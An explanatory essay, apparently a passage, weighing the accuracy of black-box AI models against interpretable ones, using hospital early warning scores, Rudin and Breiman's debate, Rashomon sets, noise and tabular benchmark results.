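# Black-Box AI Models: Whether Their Benefits Outweigh Their Opacity

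## What is a black-box model, and what is the case for using one?

A black-box model is an AI model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow, either because the model is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can see how it reaches each output. Doctors, courts, lenders and scientists use both kinds, and the people who build them disagree about when a black box is worth using. Defenders point to its accuracy and to the patterns it has found that people had missed. Critics doubt that a model usually has to be opaque to be that accurate, and they worry about mistakes that nobody can notice.

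Hospitals face the choice when they pick an early warning score, which staff use to spot deteriorating patients in time. Up to one inpatient in twenty deteriorates during a stay. The scorecard in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) needs only pen and paper. Six routine measurements (breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness) each score up to 3 points depending on how far they are from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. A total of 5 triggers an urgent review, and 7 an emergency one. New confusion scores 3 points, so a patient on oxygen who becomes confused reaches 5 even if every other reading is normal, and anyone who looks at the chart can see why.

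The alternative is a model called eCARTv5, which uses 97 inputs, including laboratory results and recent trends in vital signs. Churpek, Carey and colleagues, who built it, concede in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) that models of its type are complex and hard to interpret. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared eCARTv5 with the original NEWS on the records of 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the north-eastern United States. The original NEWS performs almost identically to the 2017 update.

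They measured accuracy mainly by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gave scores of 7 and 4 to two patients who later deteriorated, and 5, 2 and 1 to three who stayed stable. Pairing each patient who deteriorated with each who stayed stable gives six pairs. The patient who deteriorated has the higher score in five of them (the exception is the pair scored 4 and 5), so the AUC is five sixths, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

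In the study, NEWS scored 0.829 and eCARTv5 scored 0.895. At a threshold of 5, NEWS would have flagged 115,301 patients, including 14,055 of the 16,693 who deteriorated. At a threshold with about the same sensitivity, eCARTv5 would have flagged 73,761 patients, including 13,989 who deteriorated. It would have missed 66 more deteriorating patients than NEWS but given staff about 41,500 fewer alarms.

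That evidence for the black box needs some discounting. The same research group built eCARTv5, and the authors' affiliations include AgileMD, the company that obtained its regulatory clearance. More important, the two scores use different information. Churpek and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their model's lead over an older, simpler version of eCART comes from the new method, the trend data or more recent records. Complex methods also do not always perform better. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) report that two methods that combine many decision trees did worse than NEWS2 at a hospital in Wigan, England, while a conventional statistical formula that adds up weighted inputs did better.

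### Where opacity comes from

People can mean different things when they call a model a black box. Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 article, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) labels them intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch.

Some models are black boxes because their owners keep them secret. The usual example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would count as interpretable if its owner published it. She adds that secrecy and complexity cause different problems. Outsiders who study a complicated public model at least know which inputs it uses, but they may not even be able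 to run a secret one, however simple it is. And because a rival could easily reverse-engineer a short formula, the seller has a reason to make it longer.

Opacity due to technical illiteracy varies from person to person. A statistician can read a regression formula that means nothing to most patients. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) gives the example of a bank's system for assessing loans. The same system can be clear enough to the teller and opaque to the engineer, because the teller needs to know what to type in and which output to pass on, while the engineer needs to know the variables in between.

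Cognitive mismatch is the hard kind of opacity to overcome because it affects experts too. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had already encountered a version of it in computer simulations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts that these run through more relevant steps than a human can follow. Under Humphreys's 2009 definition, which Zednik quotes, a system is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which Zednik takes to be the steps or states that one could cite to explain the output. Humphreys calls the opacity essential if the person could not come to know these elements. This limit is practical and depends on time, money and computing power, so better tools may reduce the number of essentially opaque systems without eliminating them.

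Neural networks fit this description in two ways. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) finds opacity both in the finished function and in the process that produced it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) points out that even full access to a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may not show why it gave a particular output.

Under Burrell's scheme, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adopts, different forms of opacity need different remedies. A court order could force disclosure of how COMPAS works, and a course in statistics teaches people to read a regression formula, but neither helps much with a network that has billions of weights. The case for black boxes rests almost wholly on complexity, because secrecy adds nothing to accuracy. Edelson and colleagues tested a proprietary score from Epic, a large American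 vendor of health-record software. Nobody had published a study of the score's development, and its AUC was 0.808, lower than the paper scorecard's.

### From scorecards to language models

NEWS2 is a linear scorecard, which means it adds up points. A decision tree is a set of branching yes-or-no questions with a prediction at the end of each branch. Rudin gives a very small one, a list of three rules for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone of any age with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

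An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, replaces points with curves. In an EBM for loan default, one curve would give the risk for each level of debt, another would give the risk for each length of credit history, and a few small grids would cover pairs of inputs that matter jointly. The lender would read a value off each curve and grid and add the values up. A related additive model won a prize in a 2018 credit-scoring contest whose organisers had told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards.

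Gradient-boosted trees, the method behind eCARTv5, also produce a sum, in this case of the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A person can read any single tree but not the total, because one input, such as breathing rate, can appear in hundreds of places, each time combined with something else. A deep neural network, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers. Training, not a person, sets the weights. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a very large deep network whose basic training is to predict the next piece of a text. Beisbart (2026) observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to say why AI systems produce certain outputs.

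The scorecard, the small tree and the EBM usually count as interpretable, while boosted trees, deep networks and language models count as black boxes. The boundary is disputable, partly because a model's size matters as much as its type. Rudin complains that older tree-building methods might use 200 conditions where 5 would do, and nobody can take in 200 conditions at a glance. But a bank's list of grounds for refusal could run to several pages and still be clear to a rejected applicant, who needs to see only the one that applied. Rudin and her colleagues have even built deep networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as a sparrow's head, so that a person can check some of the reasoning. She concludes that interpretability has no single definition and means different things in different fields.

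*On the opacity of deep neural networks* raises a more radical doubt by arguing that in a sense these networks are not opaque at all. This is partly right, since anyone who has the model file can inspect every weight and repeat every multiplication. But Zednik has a good reply, that the weights are often the wrong thing to know. Many networks form high-level representations that do not map neatly onto individual weights, and an explanation would have to mention those representations.

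### Holm's defence

Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, published a short defence of black boxes in *Science* in 2019. She had asked colleagues in the physical sciences and engineering why they avoided methods such as deep learning, and a substantial majority said they did not know how to interpret the results. Holm thought it hasty to reject such methods entirely, since scientists base many decisions on judgement and experience that they cannot fully explain, and others still accept their conclusions.

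One of Holm's own examples shows why the comparison with human judgement is weaker than it looks. An engineer and an AI system may both learn to predict whether a bridge will collapse, but only the engineer can explain the prediction using physical models that other people can check. Her argument depends on three kinds of use, though, and not really on this comparison.

The case for a black-box model is easiest to make when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one. Advertising is the standard example. Holm adds one from materials science, her own field, where researchers have to outline the features in microscope images by hand. The work is so slow that people design doctoral theses to avoid it. A neural network does it with high but imperfect accuracy, and the time saved outweighs a few disputed pixels.

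Holm also thinks people should use a black box when it gives the best results available, even if errors have serious consequences. She cites AI that helps radiologists find cancers, which she says causes little controversy partly because a doctor checks the answer. Self-driving cars are more controversial because nobody can step in before a life-or-death decision. Holm still expects them to become safer than human drivers. She thinks people can use objective measures to determine when that happens, but that whether to hand over control remains a question of values.

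Her remaining case concerns research, where a strange but correct output can prompt people to ask why. Researchers began looking for a difference between male and female retinas after a network could tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which no one had known was possible.

Holm cautions that the arguments from low harm and from best results assume an ideal black box and a user who can calculate the harm of errors and define "best" unambiguously. Real systems may be biased, fail outside the conditions of their training, or be brittle (easily fooled). These faults compound one another. A biased model causes harm that its owner never counted, and a brittle one has blind spots that can produce very bad decisions. A black box also cannot identify causes or provide understanding. The retina researchers had to use interpretable methods instead of their black box to find out how the eyes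 differ.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should build models that are interpretable from the start, rather than build a black box and explain it with a second model, whose explanation may not match what the first one did. She calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on data in rows and columns with meaningful features, and that because many different models tend to fit the same data, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable.

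Being able to read a model can even help make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Accuracy improved more after people read the models, found false assumptions and corrected the data.

Rudin also describes harms that an AUC measured on clean records does not capture. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and she suspects that many do not know this. They could see the omission if the formula were published. Clerks can also make typing errors, and if each of 130 factors has a 1 per cent chance of being entered wrongly, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

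Rudin admits that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that some field may yet need a complete black box for a high-stakes decision, though she had not come across such a field. Her experience was mostly in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where data often come in tables, so it is weaker evidence about images or text. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she says that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for a large language model.

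In the same interview she accepts black boxes where errors matter little, and where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines the organs in a medical scan. This is nearly the same as Holm's example of the microscope images. They still differ on whether to use a black box for high-stakes decisions that nobody can easily check, and on whether it gives the best result there.

To settle that for the hospital ward, someone would have to measure the accuracy gap between eCARTv5 and the best readable model that can be built from the same 97 inputs, since a seven-item card is too weak a comparison. To judge safety, the hospital would also have to ask what happens when the patients or the record-keeping change, and whether a nurse would notice a wrong score. To judge accountability, it would have to ask what it could tell the family of a patient whom the score had missed. Discovery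 matters little on a ward, where the staff want an alarm they can act on. For a biologist it may outweigh everything else, because she can test a strange prediction in the laboratory before anyone relies on it.

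## Does accuracy require complexity?

Statisticians were arguing over whether readable models must be less accurate long before eCARTv5 existed. Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who helped invent the modern decision tree and the random forest, made the best-known argument that they usually are. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Most, 98 per cent by his estimate, assume a formula for how nature produced the data, estimate the numbers in it and draw conclusions from them. The rest treat the mechanism as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts cases it wasn't trained on.

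Breiman sided with the minority, but he thought their more accurate models were harder to understand. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability. After he showed one to a group of Colorado judges to explain delays in criminal trials, he heard one judge tell another that he had always known a certain district was dragging its feet. But he gave trees only a B for prediction. He compared single trees with random forests on ten datasets. The single trees were built with CART, a method he and three colleagues had published in 1984. A random forest grows perhaps 100 trees, with some randomness in each, and lets them vote. The forests made fewer errors on all ten datasets. In recognising letters of the alphabet, the single tree had an error rate of 12.4 per cent and the forest 3.4 per cent. But nobody can follow the votes of 100 trees, so Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability. He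 called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, and advised people to get the accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

In one of several replies the journal printed, Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), said he had not met the dilemma in his own work. He had built a scorecard from 27 characteristics of each borrower. He assumed it must be missing some interactions between the characteristics, but nothing he added improved its accuracy on new cases. A colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights did slightly worse on the same data. Hoadley joked about a "Ping-Pong theorem": if Breiman revealed how well his best forest did, Fair, Isaac could build a scorecard to beat it, and then Breiman could build a better forest.

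Breiman answered that Fair, Isaac was an exception. Neither man had enough evidence to settle the question. Hoadley described one dataset and his company's general experience. Some of the products he called interpretable had up to 100 characteristics and 20 separate scorecards for different groups of customers. Breiman's comparison included only one kind of simple model, built in one way.

### Many good models

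Breiman's article also contains the idea that later researchers used against his dilemma. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. An analyst who wants to predict something from the best 5 of 30 variables has about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and usually many of them have an error within 1 per cent of the lowest. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

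Breiman saw this mainly as a problem for the larger culture, since two statisticians could fit different formulas equally well and draw opposite conclusions. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, stresses that models with similar fit can process the data in substantially different ways. For example, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report that seven methods predicted default with accuracies between 69.7 and 73.8 per cent on the loan data that FICO released for the 2018 credit-scoring contest. Scrambling one input, an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, raised the loss (a measure of error) by 18 per cent for boosted trees but by only 1 per cent for a readable scorecard, which got its information from other inputs.

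If there are many good models, perhaps one of them is simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made this hunch precise. Take a training set and a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to seven levels of questions. Let L(f) be the loss of model f, for instance the share of training cases it gets wrong. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class for which

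L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

where "best" is the model with the lowest loss and θ is a small margin. If the best tree gets 20 per cent of cases wrong and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every tree that gets at most 21 per cent wrong. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1 to 3 per cent of accuracy as a typical margin. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class, or in other words the share of models that are good.

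Semenova and colleagues start with an artificial case to show why having a large share of good models helps. They suppose that 1 per cent of a class of 100,000 models are good, and that the simple models are a random sample of 526 from that class. The chance that all 526 are bad is about 0.99 to the power of 526, or 0.5 per cent, so at least one simple model is almost certainly good.

Real simple models are not a random sample, so the argument has to assume that they are spread out enough for every good complex model to have one nearby, with outputs that differ from its own by no more than some small distance. It also requires a smooth loss, so that models with nearly the same outputs have nearly the same loss. A model well inside the margin is then surrounded by a ball of other good models. If the ball is wide enough, it contains a simple model, which is good because everything in the ball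 is good. If four such balls fit into the Rashomon set without overlapping, there are at least four good simple models.

The argument depends mostly on the requirement that simple models lie close to complex ones. If the simple models are all clustered in one part of the model class, they can miss the region of accurate models, however large it is. Semenova and colleagues admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. Rudin and colleagues argue that trees meet this requirement, partly because any boosted model is equivalent to some single tree. But that tree is deeper than the trees it replaces, so the equivalence does not show that a readable tree lies nearby.

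The measured ratios are also far below 1 per cent. Semenova and colleagues sampled seven-level trees on 38 datasets, using a margin of 5 points. The ratios they counted as large were around 10⁻³⁷ per cent, or one tree in 10³⁹, so drawing 526 trees at random would almost certainly not produce a good one. Wherever the ratio was large, five standard methods, some simple and some complex, scored within about 5 points of one another. They sometimes did so when the ratio was small, too. This is only a correlation across 38 datasets, and 5 points is a generous definition of "equally good", but it gives analysts a clue that is easy to check. If very different methods all get similar scores, it is worth looking for a simple model that does too.

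### What noise does

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes noise as the reason so many datasets have large sets of good models. It defines noise as a chance that the recorded label differs from the one the underlying pattern would give. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on whether he happens to find a job, and no record available on the day of release contains that.

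Some arithmetic shows one way in which noise brings models closer together. Suppose a model gets a share e of the true labels wrong, and chance then flips each label with probability ρ. The model is now wrong when it had the true label right and chance flipped it, or when it had the true label wrong and chance left it alone. Its new error rate is

(1 − e)ρ + e(1 − ρ) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

If the label noise rate ρ is 20 per cent, a perfect model has a measured error rate of 20 per cent, and a model that gets 5 per cent of the true labels wrong has a measured error rate of 23 per cent. The gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3, so more models fall within any fixed margin of the best.

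Semenova and colleagues emphasise an indirect link between noise and large Rashomon sets (sets of models that perform nearly as well as the best one), which runs through the analyst's choice of model class. Noise makes each model's loss vary more from case to case. Performance on the training set then becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases, because a flexible model can fit flukes. An analyst who checks the model on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in simpler classes is good, since each extra level of questions adds bad trees much faster than good ones. They proved this for trees under certain assumptions and saw the same trend for trees and linear models across 19 datasets. When they added noise to real data, held-out tests favoured shallower trees. When they instead kept the class fixed and flipped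 up to 25 per cent of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. They concede that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments like these, not from tight mathematical bounds.

Noisy labels make it harder to identify the best model. If chance flips 20 per cent of the labels, no model can exceed 80 per cent accuracy except by luck. On 1,000 test cases, the standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 points, so the best possible model would usually score between 77.5 and 82.5 per cent. A simple rule whose real accuracy is 79 per cent would score in almost the same range, and nobody could tell from its score alone that a better model was possible.

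An analyst can do somewhat better by running both models on the same 1,000 cases and looking only at those where they disagree. The simple rule and the perfect model would disagree on about 17 cases, and the perfect model would be right on about 13 of them, which is moderate evidence that it is more accurate. But nobody has the perfect model, and two ordinary models each make their own mistakes. If they disagree on 100 of the 1,000 cases, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 1 percentage point, so a 1-point lead could easily be chance. With 100,000 test cases and the same rate of disagreement, that lead would be ten standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. For a lender with a million applicants, it would mean 10,000 more correct decisions.

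Noise is a limited argument for simplicity, because it lowers the best accuracy any model can reach without making the underlying pattern simpler. With the same 20 per cent of labels flipped, a rule that got a tenth of the true labels wrong would score 74 per cent, while a perfect rule would score 80. Noise favours the simple model when that model is close to the truth, or when there are too few training cases for a complex model to learn the rest. The longer route that Semenova and colleagues describe also weakens with more training cases, because their bound on the gap between training and test performance shrinks.

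### Noisy and noise-free problems

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that researchers have long disagreed about whether accuracy requires complexity because those who worked on one kind of problem, noisy or noise-free, drew general conclusions that did not hold for the other. In a noisy problem, such as predicting reoffending or loan default, two people with identical records can have different outcomes. In a noise-free problem, such as identifying whether a photograph contains a chair, the input determines the answer. Rudin thinks complex networks have transformed work on noise-free problems, chiefly those involving images and language, but have achieved little on many noisy ones because there was little room for improvement.

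Breiman's own results fit this fairly well. On his diabetes data, even the forest got 24.2 per cent of cases wrong, and the single tree was only 1.1 points worse. On handwritten digits, which people can read almost perfectly, the forest's error rate was 6.2 per cent and the tree's was 17.1 per cent. One dataset, on types of glass, does not fit, because the forest got 22.0 per cent wrong and still beat the tree by more than 8 points. But it had only 214 samples in six classes, so it is weak evidence either way.

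This argument fits language less well. Predicting the next piece of a text is a noisy problem, because most sentences could continue in several ways. There also seem to be many good models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how large networks can reach the same performance with different internal mechanisms, and proposes fixing in advance which concepts a model uses, so that different training runs give comparable explanations. Yet enormous networks predict text far better than any model that a person can read, such as a scorecard of word counts. Noise and a large Rashomon set therefore don't guarantee an accurate simple model unless simple models also lie close to complex ones.

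The same goes for noisy outcomes that people try to predict from images. Whether a patient will have a heart attack within five years depends partly on chance, but if the input is a retinal photograph, a short list of rules about individual pixels is unlikely to capture the predictive information in it. Rudin's conclusion is much more likely to hold for tables with meaningful columns.

Noise also depends on what the analyst has measured. Breiman remarked that "noise" usually refers to the effects of unmeasured variables. A ward that records only six vital signs faces a noisier problem than one that also has laboratory results, even if the patients are the same. A problem is therefore noisy relative to the current inputs, and a model with better inputs may well beat any model, simple or complex, that lacks them.

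### Finding the simple model

Rudin's second explanation for Breiman's results is that he judged simple models by poor examples. The risk of reoffending drops with age and then levels off, but a linear formula can only make it rise or fall steadily. An additive model such as an EBM can fit that curve and remain readable. CART builds a tree by choosing the question that best separates the cases at each branch, then prunes it, without searching for the best tree overall.

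CART can miss a simple, accurate tree because it chooses splits one at a time. Suppose a drug works only for women under 50 and men over 50, and that the four combinations of sex and age group are equally common. Splitting patients by sex alone leaves two groups in which half the patients benefit, and so does splitting them by age alone. Neither split improves prediction by itself, so CART may use neither. But a tree that splits by both predicts every case correctly, and an algorithm that compares whole trees can find it.

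Such algorithms now exist. On the FICO loan data, one called GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find a tree with seven endpoints and an accuracy of about 72 per cent. Rudin and colleagues compare this with 72.3 per cent for boosted trees and 72.2 per cent for an eight-layer neural network. Another, TreeFARMS, lists every sparse tree within a chosen margin of the best, and it found 1,365 on data about COMPAS. People can then browse the set for a tree that also fits what they know about the subject. CART rarely produced a tree good enough for such a set, even when researchers reran it many times on different subsamples. These results are good evidence that Breiman's ten comparisons overstated how much accuracy is lost by using a readable tree, though they don't show by how much on his own datasets.

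The theory shows that a good simple model is likely to exist, but not how to find it, and the search can take a lot of computation. Finding the best sparse tree or scorecard can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. Rudin and colleagues say that the listing algorithms take minutes on most problems of reasonable size, but that trees are much harder to optimise than additive models. One of the shortcuts they recommend takes its candidate questions from a boosted black box. Researchers are still working on faster methods, as in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026). When a search fails, an analyst cannot easily tell whether no good simple model exists or the algorithm missed it.

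A simple model's accuracy also depends on what it is trained to match. In his reply to Hoadley, Breiman described an investment firm that picked stocks with neural networks and kept its clients happy by showing them small trees fitted to the networks' outputs. A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so copying it involves no noise, and Rudin and colleagues accept that a simple copy will generally lose some accuracy. A simple tree trained on the actual, noisy stock returns would not have that disadvantage. The firm may therefore have shown its clients poor copies of the networks even if a tree trained on returns could have been as accurate as the networks.

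### What if the advantage comes from other data?

The discussion so far concerns models that learn from the same data. Semenova and colleagues define the Rashomon set for one training set and one class of models, and they challenge the belief that a more flexible model will extract more from that data. A pretrained model may have a different advantage because it has already learned from other data. For data in rows and columns, the main examples are tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tables.

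Suppose a hospital has records of 300 patients with a rare disease. Thousands of models may fit these records about equally well but make different predictions for the next patient. A pretrained network may predict better because it has learned from other data how such variables tend to behave. A simple model that predicts nearly as well for future patients may still exist, since noise limits the accuracy of both equally, but the hospital could not identify it from the 300 records alone. It could train a simple model to imitate the network, which might lose some accuracy, or build the outside knowledge into a simple model by hand, as doctors do when they require that a risk score never fall as a tumour grows.

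Pretraining can also change which inputs a model can use. A language model may extract from doctors' notes that a patient lives alone, a fact missing from the hospital's data table. This extra information makes the prediction problem less noisy, so a scorecard restricted to the table cannot match the model's accuracy, however well it is optimised. The hospital might still get a readable model by having the network turn the notes into a few new columns and adding those to the scorecard. People could then inspect the scoring, but not how the network processed the notes.

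## How much more accurate are opaque models in tests?

On data in tables, the best opaque models now beat the leading readable model on nearly every dataset in the main public benchmark. A model can win every comparison by a tiny margin, so these wins don't measure the size of the accuracy gap, which varies a great deal with the dataset, the number of records and the choice of readable model.

The benchmark, TabArena, is a leaderboard that researchers update as new methods appear. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (*TabArena*, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They rejected duplicates, very small tables, artificial data and tables with data leaks that nobody could undo. Only 39 of the 300 datasets in one earlier benchmark met their criteria. Of the 51 they kept, 38 involve predicting a category, such as whether a customer will leave, and 13 involve predicting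 a number, such as a price. The organisers train each method on part of a dataset and test it on the rest, 9 to 30 times with different splits.

They then convert the results to Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Every dataset is a match between each pair of methods, and the method with the lower error wins. If one method's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

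1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1,000. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries, including these six:

| Method | Readable? | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (tabular foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
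| LimiX-2 (tabular foundation model) | No | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| LightGBM (gradient-boosted trees), tuned and ensembled | No | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | Mostly | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, tuned and ensembled | No | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | Mostly | 988 | 33.8% |

The organisers made each tuned and ensembled entry by trying about 200 settings and combining the predictions of several good versions. A combination of EBMs is harder to interpret than one EBM, but this makes little difference to the comparison here, since a single tuned EBM has a rating of 1,220 and an improvability of 21.2 per cent.

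Kumo-Tabular's lead of 703 points over the EBM implies it should win 98 per cent of their matches, or about 50 of the 51. But Elo ratings depend only on which model wins, not on the margin. If one model had an AUC of 0.801 on every dataset and another had 0.800, the first would win every match and its rating would become much higher, even though hardly any user would notice the difference.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines improvability as how much worse a model is than the best model on each dataset. It is the percentage by which switching to the best method would cut the model's error, averaged over the datasets. Suppose the best AUC on some yes-or-no task is 0.900, so the error is 0.100. A model with an improvability of 4.4 per cent on that task would have an AUC of about 0.895. At the EBM's 20.6 per cent the AUC would be 0.874, and at the linear model's 33.8 per cent it would be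 0.849. Using the EBM might therefore typically lose 2 points of AUC, which is a moderate loss.

Kumo-Tabular leads the EBM by about 620 Elo points when the task is to predict a category and by about 1,245 when it is to predict a number, but the difference in improvability is about 16 percentage points in both cases. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the two kinds of task use different measures of error. Even so, Kumo-Tabular's advantage is clearly not twice as large when predicting numbers.

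Most of the gap between the EBM and the top of the leaderboard is recent, because it lies between the boosted trees and the newer foundation models. LightGBM, a standard choice for tables before the foundation models arrived, would beat the EBM in about 71 per cent of matches, and its improvability is only 3.5 points lower. The EBM ranks above the tuned random forest, the kind of model Breiman favoured for its accuracy.

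### What a tabular foundation model learns in advance

A tabular foundation model takes the labelled rows together with the rows to predict, and makes all its predictions without changing its weights. TabPFN-3, which Prior Labs released in May 2026, can handle a table of a million rows, and its classification version has 53 million weights.

Many of these networks have trained only on artificial tables. Cheng and colleagues generate such tables for their own model, TabAbax, which came eleventh. Their program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, computes each variable from its causes with a randomly chosen function, hides some of the variables, and picks one of the rest as the target. It discards tables in which nothing can predict the target. The network learns to fill in missing target values across many of these tables.

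An experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports the idea that the advantage comes partly from outside the dataset. They trained an existing network on better artificial tables without changing its design. Its Elo rating for predicting numbers rose from 1,688 to 1,916, but its rating for predicting categories rose by only 12 points. The artificial tables contain no facts about patients or borrowers, so the network could learn from them only what relationships between columns tend to look like. Learning this improved its predictions on real data.

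They also warn that throwing out unpredictable tables may make the network do worse on the many real datasets that have weak signals and a lot of noise, much like the tables the program rejects. Rudin expects readable models to compete best on those problems, because noise shrinks the accuracy gap.

### Loans and heart attacks

Lending is one such problem. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods at predicting default on 14 sets of loan data. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764, without any tuning. The best conventional method, a version of gradient-boosted trees called CatBoost, had 0.750 after tuning. Given 1,000 pairs of borrowers, each with one who defaulted and one who did not, TabPFN-3 would rank about 14 more pairs correctly than CatBoost, which might still be valuable to a large lender.

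TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost was larger when there were fewer loans to learn from. The researchers cut nine of the datasets down to various sizes and ran the methods again with default settings. With 750 loans, the average AUC was 0.700 for TabPFN-3, 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression, a conventional formula that adds up weighted inputs. With 30,000 loans, TabPFN-3 averaged 0.763 and CatBoost 0.754, so the lead shrank from 0.023 to 0.009.

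Scarce defaults had a similar effect. On six large datasets, the researchers removed defaulters until they made up only 0.25 per cent of borrowers. TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost grew from about 0.012 to 0.035, and CatBoost fell slightly below logistic regression. This is consistent with pretraining making up for missing evidence, though a large portfolio with most of its defaulters removed may not behave like one where defaults are naturally rare.

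TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. Logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points on average, while CatBoost tended to overestimate the rate. AUC doesn't measure this kind of error because it depends only on the order of the scores, so the error wouldn't matter to a lender that only wants to rank applicants. But a bank that used TabPFN-3's raw predictions to decide how much money to set aside for losses would set aside too little. Baesens and colleagues note that banks usually adjust the overall level of predictions in a separate step, but they leave open how well that works when a portfolio has few defaults.

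The 33 methods did not include an EBM, so the study does not measure the gap between the best opaque model and the best readable one. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models, including an EBM, logistic regression and two tabular foundation models. Each model used 37 inputs from an American health survey of 442,067 people to predict who had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack.

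The EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, compared with 0.8440 for the best model, a foundation model called TabICL, and 0.8405 for logistic regression. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat a shortfall of up to 0.005 as negligible, and the EBM fell no further than that behind any other model. It was also much faster, scoring 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

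On TabArena's scale, switching from the EBM to TabICL would cut the error by about 0.6 per cent, a small fraction of the EBM's average shortfall on the leaderboard. The gap may be small partly because both foundation models were older than the current leaders, but the size of the survey probably matters more. Both TabICL and the EBM could learn from data on about 265,000 people, and the credit results suggest that pretraining adds less as the number of records grows. The outcome is also noisy.

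Researchers found similar differences between datasets in 2022, when they compared opaque models with small readable ones on 90 classification datasets. They called the loss of performance from using a readable model the "cost of comprehensibility". The best opaque model performed better on 69 per cent of the datasets. The loss was small on most of them and very large on a few, and on some the readable model was much better. The EBM's average of 20.6 per cent could likewise combine many small losses with a few very large ones.

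That comparison put readable models at a disadvantage. It limited a tree, a set of rules or a formula to seven elements, which rules out any EBM with more than a handful of curves. The researchers also picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test data. This favoured the opaque models, because there were more of them and so one was more likely to score well by chance.

### Which readable model?

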